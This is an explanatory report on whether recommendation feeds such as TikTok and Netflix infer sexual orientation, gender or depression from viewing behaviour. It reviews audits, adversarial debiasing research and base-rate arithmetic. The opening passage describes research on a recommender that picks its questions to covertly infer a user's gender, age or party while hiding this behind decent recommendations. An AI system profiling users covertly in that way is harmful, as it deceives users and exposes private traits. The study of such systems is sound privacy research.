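They tested both on three existing sets of ratings. MovieLens had about 6,000 users with known gender and age, and Flixster had 26,000 with known gender. A smaller set covered 992 Americans who had rated up to 50 television programmes and given their gender and party. With 10 questions, the new methods were between 3% and 20% more accurate than the alternatives, depending on the data. After 20 films, the adaptive method came reasonably close to conventional methods that used a person's complete history. Those methods had AUCs of up to 0.87 for gender and 0.91 for age on MovieLens, but only 0.78 for party on the television data. The crude strategy did about as well as the adaptive one for gender on MovieLens and for party, where a few titles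 split the groups sharply.

The researchers held back 10 ratings per person and tested how well the system predicted them. The errors after questions chosen to reveal the trait were close to the errors after randomly chosen ones. The service could therefore infer the trait and still give decent recommendations, so users would have had trouble noticing.

The experiment replayed old data and did not question live users, so the system could ask only about films each person had already rated. It covered gender, age and political party, but not sexual orientation. The paper does not report any company using the method. It does show that a system can infer a trait from far fewer reactions than a long viewing history contains, provided it chooses which reactions to collect. That makes the speed people report on TikTok less surprising, even if no one designed the feed to find out anything about them.

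### What the recommendations give away

House could see only her home page, not her vector, and anyone looking over her shoulder saw the same page. It therefore matters how much the recommended titles alone reveal about a trait. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) tested this in *Gender In Gender Out* by giving a classifier only each user's top 50 recommendations.

The classifier was scored with macro F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every group equally, regardless of size. On the larger of the two MovieLens datasets, always guessing the most common gender scored 0.42, and the classifier scored 0.50. For music listeners on Last.fm, the figures were 0.37 and 0.49. The recommender that produced these lists never received gender as an input. The classifier also beat the baseline for age, occupation and location, usually by a small margin.

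Slokom and colleagues rightly call this signal weak. A stranger who knew only someone's recommendations would often guess their gender wrong. Gender is also easier to infer than orientation in one respect, because men and women are both large groups. However, the classifier used only which titles were recommended, not what they were about. A person who sees a row of lesbian dramas on a home page can also draw on their subject matter.

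### Taking a trait out of the vectors

If a trait is a direction among the latent factors, engineers might be able to remove that direction and keep the rest. Resheff and colleagues tried this on MovieLens. They first confirmed that the user vectors revealed gender and age, though the system had used neither to make its recommendations. In a data set where 71.7% of users were men, a simple classifier given these vectors identified gender correctly for up to 77.8% of users. It chose the correct one of seven age brackets for up to 44.9%, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the largest bracket.

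Their remedy is adversarial training, in which two parts of a system have opposing goals. They trained a small predictor to infer gender and age from the user vectors. At every step, they also adjusted the vectors both to improve recommendations and to make the predictor less accurate. A setting, λ, controls how much weight the second goal gets.

The predictor's accuracy fell to the level of guessing for both traits when the vectors had 10 numbers and λ was 0.1. Recommendations became only slightly less accurate. The original system placed the last film a user watched, which was held out of training, among its top 10 suggestions for 3.05% of users. The altered system did so for 2.88%, a relative loss of about 6%.

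The evidence that the information was actually removed is more mixed. Other kinds of classifier also failed to find it, but the researchers ran that check with λ at 1, where the success rate was 2.43%, a relative loss of about 20%. With longer vectors, of 50 numbers, the same setting made gender easier to predict. The predictor identified it for 86% of users, compared with 77.8% before any treatment. Resheff and colleagues suspect that the training had become unstable. They also say that the method comes with no guarantee, and cite work on text in which a newly trained classifier recovered information that a similar procedure had seemed to remove.

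In *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning*, Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2020) gave their simulated attacker more information by combining the items a user had rated with the new recommendations. Other researchers had proposed scrambling a user's ratings before the recommender receives them. Beigi and colleagues argue that this does not protect someone who later accepts the system's suggestions, because the new purchases can reveal the trait again.

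RAID, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025, works without an opponent. It measures how the vectors of each group, such as men and women, are spread out and computes a common distribution between them. Training then moves each group's vectors towards that distribution until, ideally, the groups can't be distinguished. The method places the common distribution nearer to the larger group, to disturb fewer users' vectors, and keeps it from becoming so compact that everyone's taste looks the same.

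Tests of RAID covered four datasets, including one from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, and three types of recommender. On average, RAID reduced recommendation quality by about 6%, compared with about 15% for adversarial training and nearly 60% for adding random noise to the vectors. On MovieLens, RAID lowered an attacker's accuracy at guessing gender, averaged over the two groups, from between 70% and 75% to 50%, which is chance.

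Feng and colleagues write that attackers do no better than chance after RAID, but their results include exceptions. On Last.fm data from 130,046 users, with a graph-based recommender, the attacker still guessed gender with 64% accuracy, down from 73%. It guessed which of three age groups a user belonged to with 48% accuracy, down from 58%, where chance is 33%. For the same listeners with a neural recommender, adversarial training raised the attacker's accuracy on gender from 72% to 98%. Resheff and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure seven years earlier.

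Both methods require some users whose gender or orientation is on record, because training uses that information to remove the trait. A company that holds no data on sexual orientation, as Spotify says of itself, would first have to ask some of its users about theirs. Engineers also cannot remove every trait in advance because, as Resheff and colleagues point out, a vector stripped of everything associated with people's choices would leave nothing on which to base recommendations.

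The average loss of 6% may also hide larger losses for some users. If a user's vector carried no information about orientation, the system could not show gay romances to gay users more often than to everyone else. Most viewers would hardly notice, but the young woman in Newcastle who explored her identity by scrolling through an anonymous profile would lose much of what she valued in the feed. Because so few users are like her, her loss would barely change the average.

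## How short-video feeds learn what holds a user

A short-video feed can collect evidence about a user faster than a service like Netflix. It plays one video at a time, the user stays or swipes, and the system records the response before choosing the next one. Each video is therefore a small test, much like the film questions Bhagat and colleagues had their hypothetical dishonest recommender ask.

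A Netflix home page shows dozens of titles at once. When a viewer picks one, Netflix cannot easily tell whether she rejected the others or never noticed them, and she may not choose again until the next evening. On TikTok she responds to every video, because even letting it play is a response. For *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) collected viewing histories from 100 TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day.

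A hypothetical example shows how much a feed can learn from a few swipes. Suppose one user in ten enjoys fishing videos. These fans watch 80% of the fishing videos they see and skip the rest, while everyone else watches only 20%. The odds that a new user is a fan start at 1 to 9. Each fishing video he watches multiplies those odds by four, and each one he skips divides them by four. One watched video raises the probability that he is a fan from 10% to about 31%, a second to 64% and a third to 88%. If he skips the first one instead, the probability falls below 3%.

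Suppose also that fans tap "like" on 8% of fishing videos and other people on 2%. A single like then multiplies the odds that a user is a fan by four, so a skip is as informative as a like. But a fan taps "like" on only about one in 12 fishing videos, while he watches or skips every one.

A user of a short-video feed does not have to choose or search for anything. Someone who would never type a question about their sexuality into a search box may still watch a coming-out video to the end when it appears.

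### Watch time as a signal

Netsafe's leaflet *Control your scroll on TikTok* lists watch time (how long a user stays with a video) and whether the user finished the video as separate things TikTok's system can learn from.

Watch time matters to TikTok's business. *What Makes TikTok Tick* describes an internal company document that an employee gave to The New York Times out of concern about videos that could encourage self-harm. TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic. According to the document, the company's main goal is to add daily active users, which depends mainly on how long people spend in the app and whether they return. The document also contains a simplified formula for scoring videos that includes expected play time.

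A formula of this kind can favour a video that the user is unlikely to like. Suppose a like is worth 10 points and each second of expected viewing is worth 1. Video A has a 2% chance of a like and an expected viewing time of 8 seconds, so it scores 0.2 + 8 = 8.2. Video B has a 6% chance of a like but an expected viewing time of only 5 seconds, so it scores 0.6 + 5 = 5.6. The feed plays A, though the user is three times as likely to like B. (These weights are invented, and different ones could reverse the order.)

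### Exploring and exploiting

If a feed showed a fishing fan nothing but fishing, it would never detect that he also enjoys old cars. Exploitation means showing topics that have already held the user's attention, and exploration means trying others to see whether they do too. The simplest way to combine them is to choose a fixed share of videos at random, say one in ten, and play the highest-scoring video the rest of the time. More random picks uncover new interests sooner, but they also show the user more videos he doesn't care about.

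TikTok describes the mix of videos in its feed only in general terms. It says that videos that do not seem relevant to a user's expressed interests are an "important and intentional" part of the feed, because they give the user a chance to discover new subjects and help the system gauge what is popular with a wider audience.

Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, have published more detail about how quickly such a system can adapt. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a recommender that continues training while people use it:

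1. One stream of data records what users do, such as clicking or liking. Another records the information the model had when it made each recommendation.
2. A program pairs the two, using a unique key for each request, to make a training example.
3. Training machines use the example to adjust the model.
4. At intervals of minutes, they copy the changes to the machines that serve recommendations.

The models can take up several terabytes, so the frequent updates cover only the vectors (the latent factors) that have changed since the last copy. Liu and colleagues justify these updates by noting that a user's interest can shift from one minute to the next. If a system retrained only overnight, what someone watched at eight in the evening could not change the model until the next day. They report that ByteDance uses Monolith in BytePlus Recommend, a product for other businesses. The paper is therefore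 good evidence of what ByteDance's engineers can build, but applying it to TikTok's feed is an inference.

*Trinity* (2024) reports live experiments on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok. The engineers added components that fetch videos to match several of a user's interests at once, minor interests, or long-term interests. They randomly assigned users to the old system or a new one, then compared watch time and how many days and hours people were active. The components for multiple interests and long-term interests each increased active days and hours. A version that sampled topics uniformly, regardless of how the user had responded to them before, had no such benefit.

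This suggests that variety works better when it follows responses the user has already given, including weak ones. A few extra seconds spent on videos by bisexual creators could be enough for such a system to try several more.

### The Wall Street Journal's test

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal tested TikTok with about 100 automated accounts, to which it assigned interests. One account's assigned interests were sadness and depression. After it had watched 224 videos in 36 minutes, an average of less than 10 seconds each, 93% of its feed was about those subjects.

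TikTok replied that bots do not behave like people. This is a reasonable objection to the 93% figure, because someone who watches sad videos will probably also watch football or recipes, and may eventually tire of them, whereas the bot had only one interest. The objection is weaker against the speed at which the feed learned that interest, since a person who lingered on the same videos would have sent the same signals. The 93% figure also comes from a single account, in a version of TikTok that is now five years old.

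### What later audits found

Researchers have since run many such tests, called audits. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), bots typically saw strong amplification of their assigned interests within about 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of browsing. The Journal's test involved a similar number of videos, but these bots spent nearly three times as long on each one, so the number of responses may matter more than the time spent browsing. At the viewing rate in Masood and colleagues' histories, a user would see 200 videos in less than a day. Even in the most strongly personalised feeds, about a third of the videos were on other subjects.

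Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found it hard to repeat earlier audits, and the work took about nine person-months. The published code for one earlier study was missing essential parts, and the link to another study's code did not work. One set of bots had followed a sports event that was long over by the time of the repeat attempt. Some earlier bots had watched a smaller share of each video they were supposed to be interested in than of other videos.

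Mosnar and colleagues redesigned the test and ran it in January and February 2025 with new accounts on TikTok's website. They compared pairs of accounts that differed in one respect, such as location, liking certain videos or watching them for longer. Each account was meant to see 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. Watching had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas the earlier audits had found that following a creator did. Playing a matching video twice had only slightly more effect than playing it once, but playing it four times clearly increased the share of matching videos. Among accounts with assigned topics, about 36% of videos matched the topic.

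The ranking of watching above liking and following is uncertain. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the bots' data from TikTok under European privacy law, the watch histories were almost complete, but most accounts had no record of their likes and follows. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap. If the recommender never received the likes, the audit could not measure their effect. The effect that put watching first was also small, a fall of one to two percentage points in the similarity of the paired feeds.

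*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) used TikTok's Android app instead of the website. Its program learned by trial and error which actions brought the feed closer to a chosen subject and mood. The program got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental-health content as in a controlled comparison.

Feeds follow some interests better than others. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 automated accounts in the United States, each for up to 16 days. The polarising topics were US politics, vaccination, climate change and the flat-earth theory, with cooking as a neutral comparison. The researchers used a language model to classify whether each video matched the account's interest and point of view, based on the video's description and a transcript of its sound. The bots watched every matching video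 in full, liked it and bookmarked it, so the audit cannot separate the effects of the three actions.

In one part of the audit, eight accounts per topic searched for and watched 25 videos on their polarising topic. They then spent 15 days on the For You feed, responding to videos on that topic and to any cooking videos that appeared. The politics accounts saw 5,117 videos on their topic in total, the flat-earth accounts 735, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts 6. Cooking videos came to dominate all of these feeds except those of the politics accounts.

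Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics associated with misinformation. Popularity alone does not explain the pattern, since vaccine hashtags were used about as widely as those about US politics. Whatever the cause, how quickly a feed adapts to an interest depends on the topic as well as the viewer. None of these topics concerned sexual orientation, so the audit cannot show how readily TikTok would adapt to an interest in gay or bisexual creators.

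Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, asked whether TikTok distinguishes people in distress from people looking for help. In the first week of January 2026 they ran 30 new accounts, which received 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". After that, some accounts spent an extra 25 seconds on every video about mental health, some skipped those videos and watched others, and some watched every video for about seven seconds.

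The accounts' viewing behaviour affected their feeds much more than their earlier searches did. Mental-health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for accounts that avoided them, and 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help saw more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and those that had expressed distress saw the reverse. Both groups continued to receive some videos about suicide or self-harm.

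The difference in volume is convincingly large, but the classification of harm is less reliable. When Jamie and colleagues compared the language model's labels with one person's labels for 100 videos, its F1 score was 77% for identifying mental-health videos and only 65% for potentially harmful ones. They also argue that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, but every account had searched for something related to mental health, so there was no comparison with what a new account would have seen without such a search.

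The percentages from these audits are not directly comparable. Mosnar et al. counted a video as matching only if it had a hashtag on their list, so an untagged cat video was a miss. Jamie et al. and Pecher et al. used language models, which can identify a video's subject without a hashtag.

### What real viewing histories show

Data from real users can help test TikTok's objection to bots. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 220 people's timelines and estimated that the system chose 30% to 50% of their first thousand videos to exploit interests it had already found. The share was fairly stable after about the hundredth video. Real feeds therefore seem much more mixed than the feed of the Journal's bot programmed to linger on sad videos, though personalisation becomes established quickly.

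Masood and colleagues followed people for longer. They sorted 2.65 million videos into 100 groups, such as pets, make-up tutorials or people talking while they cook, using a model that converts a video's images and sound into numbers. On a typical day, a user received videos from about 52 groups but spent half of their watch time on five. About four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, a user's top five groups took up about 22% of their watch time.

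The feeds in this study were narrow on any given day but broad over half a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that TikTok finds a person's interests once and then repeats them. But the video groups mostly reflect how videos look and sound. A woman who watched lesbian creators cook on Monday, talk about films on Tuesday and train their dogs on Wednesday might appear to have three changing interests, and the method would miss her constant interest in lesbian creators.

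Across about 83,000 likes in the histories, the ten videos after a liked video resembled it less than the ten before it did. People seem to tap "like" after a run of similar videos, and the feed does not immediately show more of them, contrary to a common belief. A like could still change the recommendations a day later.

Even when the feed had months of data on them, the donors watched no more than a tenth of the running time of about half the videos it played. Some of these videos may have been deliberate exploration, and a tenth of a long video can be a fair amount of viewing. But if the feed predicted its users' tastes very accurately, they would presumably leave videos this early less often.

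### Interests without traits

Researchers gave each bot in these audits its interests through a list of hashtags or an instruction for a language model. The bots had no sexual orientation, personality or illness, so the audits show how fast a feed finds an interest but not whether it can infer a trait, let alone one the user has not recognised.

The bot experiments make part of the detection view plausible. If an attraction that Ellie House had not yet recognised made her linger on certain videos as consistently as a bot does, TikTok could have responded within a few hundred videos. But experiments with bots cannot show whether people linger in this way before they recognise an attraction. Viewing histories from real users could help, but Masood and colleagues compared them with the subjects of videos, not with the users' traits. A direct test would need volunteers to donate their histories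 and then report on their own attractions and identities over the following years.

Such a test would also have to distinguish attention from endorsement. People linger on things that alarm or puzzle them as well as on things they enjoy. A man who watches a video of two men kissing to the end may be attracted to one of them, shocked, or trying to work out whether he knows one of them. Someone may replay a recipe four times because the quantities are hard to hear.

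A system could use other signals to separate some of these cases. TikTok predicts likes and taps on "not interested" separately from viewing time, so it could in principle treat a long view with a like differently from one without. But many people rarely tap either button, and someone who can't look away from a frightening video is unlikely to stop and press "not interested".

Jamie and colleagues' bots that had searched in distress and those that had searched for help spent the same extra 25 seconds on mental-health videos, and they received about the same amount of that material. Their watch time did not indicate why they were watching. Similarly, a teenager who lingers on gay creators because she disapproves of them could end up with a feed much like that of a teenager who lingers because she is attracted to women. Asking them would help, but Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who never mentioned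 position when explaining their choice of stockings, suggest that either girl could be wrong about why she kept watching.

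## The view that hindsight and chance explain the accounts

On the hindsight and chance view, a feed can match a trait that its user later recognises even if the system inferred nothing about that user. Users who report such a match can be honest and right about the trait. Ellie House, for example, can be right that she is bisexual and that Netflix had already been recommending series with bisexual characters, even if the two facts are unrelated.

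### Coincidence, and who reports it

Suppose a video app has 10 million users who all consider themselves straight. Each year it randomly picks one in 20 of them and shows them a run of videos by gay or bisexual creators. If 50,000 users realise during the following year that they are gay or bisexual, about 2,500 of them will have seen such a run first by chance alone. Those 2,500 people can each tell a true and striking story about the app, but the public won't hear about the other 497,500 users who saw a run and still consider themselves straight. If one in 100 of the 2,500 writes about the experience, 25 people will publish essays saying that the app "knew", even though it picked them at random.

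A feed also has many chances to match each person by luck. Suppose it shows a user content on 40 subjects, each connected with a trait such as autism, anxiety or attraction to women, and each has a 2% chance of matching something she comes to believe about herself in the next few years. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Any of the 40 could impress her, because she did not decide beforehand which match would count.

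Real feeds respond to behaviour, and behaviour varies with traits, so the version of this argument that treats videos as randomly chosen goes too far. But coincidence can account for many of the stories even when the feed's choices are partly related to the trait. If 50,000 people later recognise the trait, and 10% of them got the run of videos compared with 5% of everyone else, then 5,000 people have a story, and about half of them would have had it anyway. None of them can tell from their own experience which half they are in.

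The 20 people in Justin Ellis's Australian study are harder for the sceptic to explain, because several of them reported such a match although the study apparently did not recruit them for it. If only one person in 20 had such a match in general, finding several in a group of 20 would be surprising. But the researchers did not interview a comparison group of straight adults, so we cannot tell how many of them have also had a feed full of queer videos, swiped past it and thought no more about it.

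### Feedback that seems personal

The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept a vague, general description as specific to them. The classic demonstration is Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, largely from a newsstand astrology book. Forer told the students, for example, that they had a good deal of unused capacity and sometimes doubted their decisions.

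Before Forer revealed the trick, the students rated how well the sketch captured their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average was 4.3, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. All but one gave the questionnaire at least a 4, although it had contributed nothing to the sketch. The most critical student accepted only five of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that a modest amount of agreement is enough for people to accept the whole description, and that they then extend this acceptance to the instrument. Someone who recognises herself in a few videos and decides that TikTok's algorithm understands her may be doing the same.

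The effect was weaker for some statements than for others. All but one of the students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 18 agreed that their sexual adjustment had presented problems for them, while nine disagreed and 12 could not tell. A claim that someone is bisexual is narrower than either statement, and most people would reject it, so the Barnum effect explains House's account poorly. It better explains feeds that seem to diagnose people, because a video that lists lost keys, unfinished jobs and daydreaming as signs of ADHD describes nearly everyone some of the time.

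Recommendations leave the user more room for interpretation than Forer's sketch did, because they contain no statement about her. One viewer may take a row of lesbian dramas as a comment on her orientation, and another may assume the dramas had good reviews.

People extend similar trust to predictions that they believe come from AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people completed sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read invented predictions about their future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. They rated the validity of favourable AI predictions at an estimated 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Ratings were 0.66 points lower for astrology and about the same for personality psychology. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe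 the AI ones.

Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally find fictitious AI predictions convincing, but their figures support this mainly for favourable predictions. Half of the participants received unfavourable predictions and rated them 1.19 points lower, at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports the same preference for favourable predictions, links it to the Barnum effect, and suggests that such predictions fit people's hopes and self-image. If this preference carries over from predictions about money to predictions about sexuality, people may be too ready to believe a feed that suggests they are gay if they would be relieved to learn it, and too ready to dismiss it if they dread it.

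People who were more interested in investing also gave higher validity ratings, by 0.27 for each extra point of interest on a five-point scale. A user who already wonders about her sexuality is presumably very interested in what her feed seems to imply about it. However, the experiment included no accurate predictions, so it cannot show how much more credit people gave the invented ones than they would have given accurate ones.

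### What people remember afterwards

A woman who now calls herself bisexual has more reason to remember the lesbian drama on her home page than the baking contest beside it. Lee and colleagues mention this tendency as confirmation bias, which leads people to seek out and remember information that supports what they already believe. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, can also make recommendations that meant nothing to her when they appeared look like clear signs of her sexuality a few years later.

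Forer also found that his students' memories of their ratings had shifted after three weeks. He told them that he had erased the names from their rating sheets, and asked them to write down from memory what they had put. Of the 32 who were present, 16 had originally given the sketch a 5. Eight of them now remembered a lower rating, and nobody remembered a higher one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem after the embarrassment of being fooled. He had no comparison group of students who still believed in the sketch, so ordinary forgetting may have contributed. However, the students' memories of how they had rated the questionnaire showed no such shift.

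Coming out changes a person's view of herself far more than a classroom trick does, so House could also have misremembered the order of events, although there is no evidence that she did.

### How many wrong guesses an accurate model makes

The sceptical case would be weaker if trait inference were accurate enough to make a chance match unlikely. Kosinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.88 for distinguishing gay from heterosexual men by their Facebook Likes, which sounds accurate enough. In their data, 4.3% of the men counted as gay. With one more assumption, these two figures are enough to calculate how often such a model would be wrong.

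This calculation assumes that the model's scores for gay men and for other men follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread, and that their averages are d standard deviations apart. Subtracting a random other man's score from a random gay man's gives a difference with an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, in the same units. The AUC is the probability that the gay man has the higher score, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. An AUC of 0.88 gives a d of about 1.66.

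The cut-off for identifying 80% of gay men has to be 0.84 standard deviations below their average score, which is 0.82 above the average for other men. About 21% of the other men score higher than that. Among 10,000 men, of whom 430 are gay, the model would correctly flag 344 gay men and wrongly flag about 1,970 others. Only about 15% of the roughly 2,300 men flagged would be gay.

A stricter cut-off makes the flags more reliable, but the model then misses most of the men it is looking for:

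| Share of gay men caught | Gay men flagged | Other men flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 344 | about 1,970 | 15% |
| 50% | 215 | about 460 | 32% |
| 20% | 86 | about 60 | 59% |

A doctor or an employer could do a lot of damage with guesses that are wrong 85% of the time. A recommender can still benefit from them, because a wrong guess leads only to a skipped video. Suppose 60% of gay men and 10% of other men would watch a certain gay love story to the end, and 15% of men, gay or not, would finish the best alternative. Among the men flagged as gay, about 17.5% would finish the love story, so the recommender does better by showing it to them, even though most of them are straight. Only about 10.6% of the men not flagged would finish it, so they should get the alternative instead.

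The user cannot tell how weak the guess was, because a video looks the same whether the system put the chance that he would enjoy it at 17% or at 95%. Most of the flagged men will swipe past the love story and forget it, but one who comes out two years later may remember it as evidence that the app knew his sexuality before he did.

The calculation applies to a single guess, but the system gains much better evidence if a user watches the love story and then several more like it. The calculation therefore weakens accounts of one surprising recommendation more than accounts of a feed that gradually filled with queer videos. But by the time a feed has filled up, the user has been watching such videos for a while and has had plenty of time to wonder why.

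### Labels from people who already know

If the people in a test have already recognised a trait in themselves, even a model with no false alarms would not show that software can detect the trait before self-recognition. Kosinski and colleagues took men's orientation from a profile field the men had filled in themselves. A man who was attracted to men but had not recognised it would probably have entered an interest in women, in which case the study counted him as heterosexual, or left the field blank, in which case it had no label for him.

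If the model identified a man who had not yet recognised his attraction, the study counted that as an error. The AUC of 0.88 could therefore understate how well the model predicts attraction before men recognise it themselves, but it could also overstate this if the model relied on Likes that came with being out.

Researchers could study the model's apparent mistakes by following the men labelled heterosexual for ten years and comparing those it had flagged with those it had not. If the flagged men came out more often, the model would have detected something their profiles did not state, though the men may already have known it.

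The choice of labels can affect how accurate a model appears, as in one study of depression. For *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) collected a year of tweets from 1,006 people who had also completed nine mental-health questionnaires. Their model had an AUC of 0.83 when they defined depression by keywords in people's own tweets, but 0.57, not much better than guessing, when they defined it by a score on a depression questionnaire.

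Part of that gap arises because the tweets supplied both the label and the clues used to predict it. The Facebook study mostly avoided this circularity, since few of the gay men in it had liked an explicitly gay page, so there is no reason to expect the figure for orientation to fall as far. Kelley and colleagues also point out that someone who announces a diagnosis on Twitter is not trying to conceal it, and probably does not belong to the undiagnosed group that such a tool is supposed to find. Their point applies to both kinds of study.

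### Records from before a diagnosis

The best reply to the sceptic comes from health research that used dated records. Because a diagnosis has a date, researchers can discard everything a person wrote after it and test whether the earlier writing predicts it. The test doesn't rely on people's memories, and it excludes anything they wrote as a result of the diagnosis.

Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, studied 683 emergency department patients at a large city hospital who had agreed to share their medical records and Facebook posts. The records of 114 patients contained a diagnosis of depression. The researchers matched each of these patients with five others who had no such diagnosis, and used only what the six had posted before the depressed patient's first recorded diagnosis. Their model used the words and phrases in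 the posts, along with 200 topics that software had found by grouping words that tend to occur together.

The model built by Eichstaedt and colleagues had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for age, sex and other demographic details alone. For patients who had posted enough, posts from the six months before the diagnosis gave 0.72, and posts from a six-month window ending three months before it gave 0.62. Accuracy improved as the diagnosis approached, as one would expect if the posts reflected a developing illness. The researchers also compared the model and standard screening questionnaires with diagnoses in medical records, and found them about equally accurate.

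They describe this accuracy as fair, but it would produce many false alarms. By the same normal-curve arithmetic, a cut-off that caught 80% of the patients with depression would also flag about 56% of those without it. In a group of 600 patients, 100 of them with depression, the model would flag about 360. About 22% of those flagged would have depression, compared with 17% of patients picked at random.

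The language that predicted depression also makes it doubtful that the model detected the condition before the patients recognised it. It included the words "tears", "cry" and "pain", and more frequent use of "I" and "me". A person who posts about crying knows that she is unhappy, even if her medical record doesn't show it. A patient's first recorded diagnosis may also come long after the actual first one, because the researchers saw the records of only one hospital system. Medical Xpress's report on the study adds that not every diagnosis in a medical record is as reliable as one from a structured clinical interview.

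*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* offers somewhat stronger support, since clinicians had confirmed all of its participants' diagnoses. From Facebook activity alone, its models could identify people with schizophrenia-spectrum or mood disorders more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. But people are often ill, and know it, long before they go into hospital. In *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits*, a manual review of posts showed that patients had often described symptoms and risks that matched their eventual diagnosis.

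Photographs seem more promising as evidence of something a person has not noticed, because few people think about the colours in their holiday pictures. Reece and Danforth (2017) looked for markers of depression in Instagram photos. They turned the photos into statistics using colour analysis, face detection and metadata (the information stored with a picture), according to *Anxious Depression Prediction in Real-time Social Data* (2019). A companion study by Reece, Danforth and others, *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data* (2017), used 279,951 tweets from 204 people, 105 of whom had depression. Its models compared favourably with general practitioners' average success in diagnosing depression.

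That comparison makes the software look better than it should. The doctors' figures came from a different population, as Reece and colleagues acknowledge, and half of the people in the Twitter study were depressed. If a test caught 80% of depressed people and wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else, about 81% of its flags would be correct among the study's 204 people, but only about 31% would be correct in a practice where one patient in ten is depressed.

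Later work on images does little to settle the matter. Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019), in *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*, found that users with signs of depression tended to choose profile pictures that showed only their own face and less positive emotion. But for 4,132 of the users, the measure of depression was itself only a language model's estimate from their tweets.

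Attempts to predict depression from language using independent labels have mostly produced weak results. In Kelley and colleagues' main analysis, tweets explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores. The same model predicted social anxiety and general anxiety at least as well, though it was not trained to do so, so it seems to have detected distress of any kind. In *Head versus heart*, Facebook language correlated with depression scores at 0.31, but age and gender alone reached 0.25. *Using language in social media posts to study the network dynamics* concludes that such data would never be good enough for predictions about individuals. Results from medical records are better, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the patients, the amount of text or how each study defined depression.

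### Searches before a cancer diagnosis

A person can have cancer for months without any idea of it, which makes cancer a fairer test of detection before self-recognition than depression is. Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016), in *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs*, looked for early signs of the most common form of pancreatic cancer in anonymised searches on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, from October 2013 to May 2015. The steps were as follows:

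1. They found people who had typed something like "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer", and kept the 1,072 who had searched for at least one relevant symptom beforehand.
2. For comparison, they took about 3.03 million people who had searched for the same symptoms but never for pancreatic cancer.
3. They discarded the last week before the diagnostic search, and trained a model on what remained of the earlier searches.
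4. They tested the model on people whom they had left out of the training, and repeated this with longer gaps before the diagnostic search.

The model had an AUC of 0.90. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000, it identified 52 of the 1,072 and produced about 30 false positives. The most useful predictor was the number of different symptoms a person had looked up. The order of the searches also mattered. Searching for back pain and then for yellow skin or eyes raised the predicted likelihood of cancer, although searching for back pain alone slightly lowered it.

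The logs for 337 of the cancer searchers went back far enough to test predictions up to 21 weeks ahead. The AUC fell from 0.91 at one week to 0.83 at 21 weeks. At the strictest cut-off, the model identified about 24 of the 337 searchers at one week and about 22 at 21 weeks.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people understand risk, objected to how the researchers presented these results. In *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?* (2017), he imagines 100,000 users, ten of whom have undetected pancreatic cancer. If the model catches 10% of cases and wrongly flags one person in 10,000, it flags 11 people, and ten of them do not have the disease. Gigerenzer chose the higher of the two false-alarm rates that the researchers emphasised, and a cancer rate less than a third of the one in their sample. At the lower false-alarm rate, the model would catch 5% of cases and about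 one flag in three would be correct. His main point still holds, because most of the people warned would be frightened for nothing.

A more basic weakness is that Paparrizos and colleagues inferred each diagnosis from what someone had typed, without checking medical records. As partial confirmation, they report that over 40% of these people searched for treatment options in the following weeks, compared with 0.5% of the comparison group at any time. Searches were also logged by browser, so a household sharing one computer could look like one person. White and Horvitz (2016), in *Evaluation of the Feasibility of Screening Patients for Early Signs*, later applied the method to lung cancer, again inferring diagnoses from searches. That extends the finding to another disease, but it is not an independent replication.

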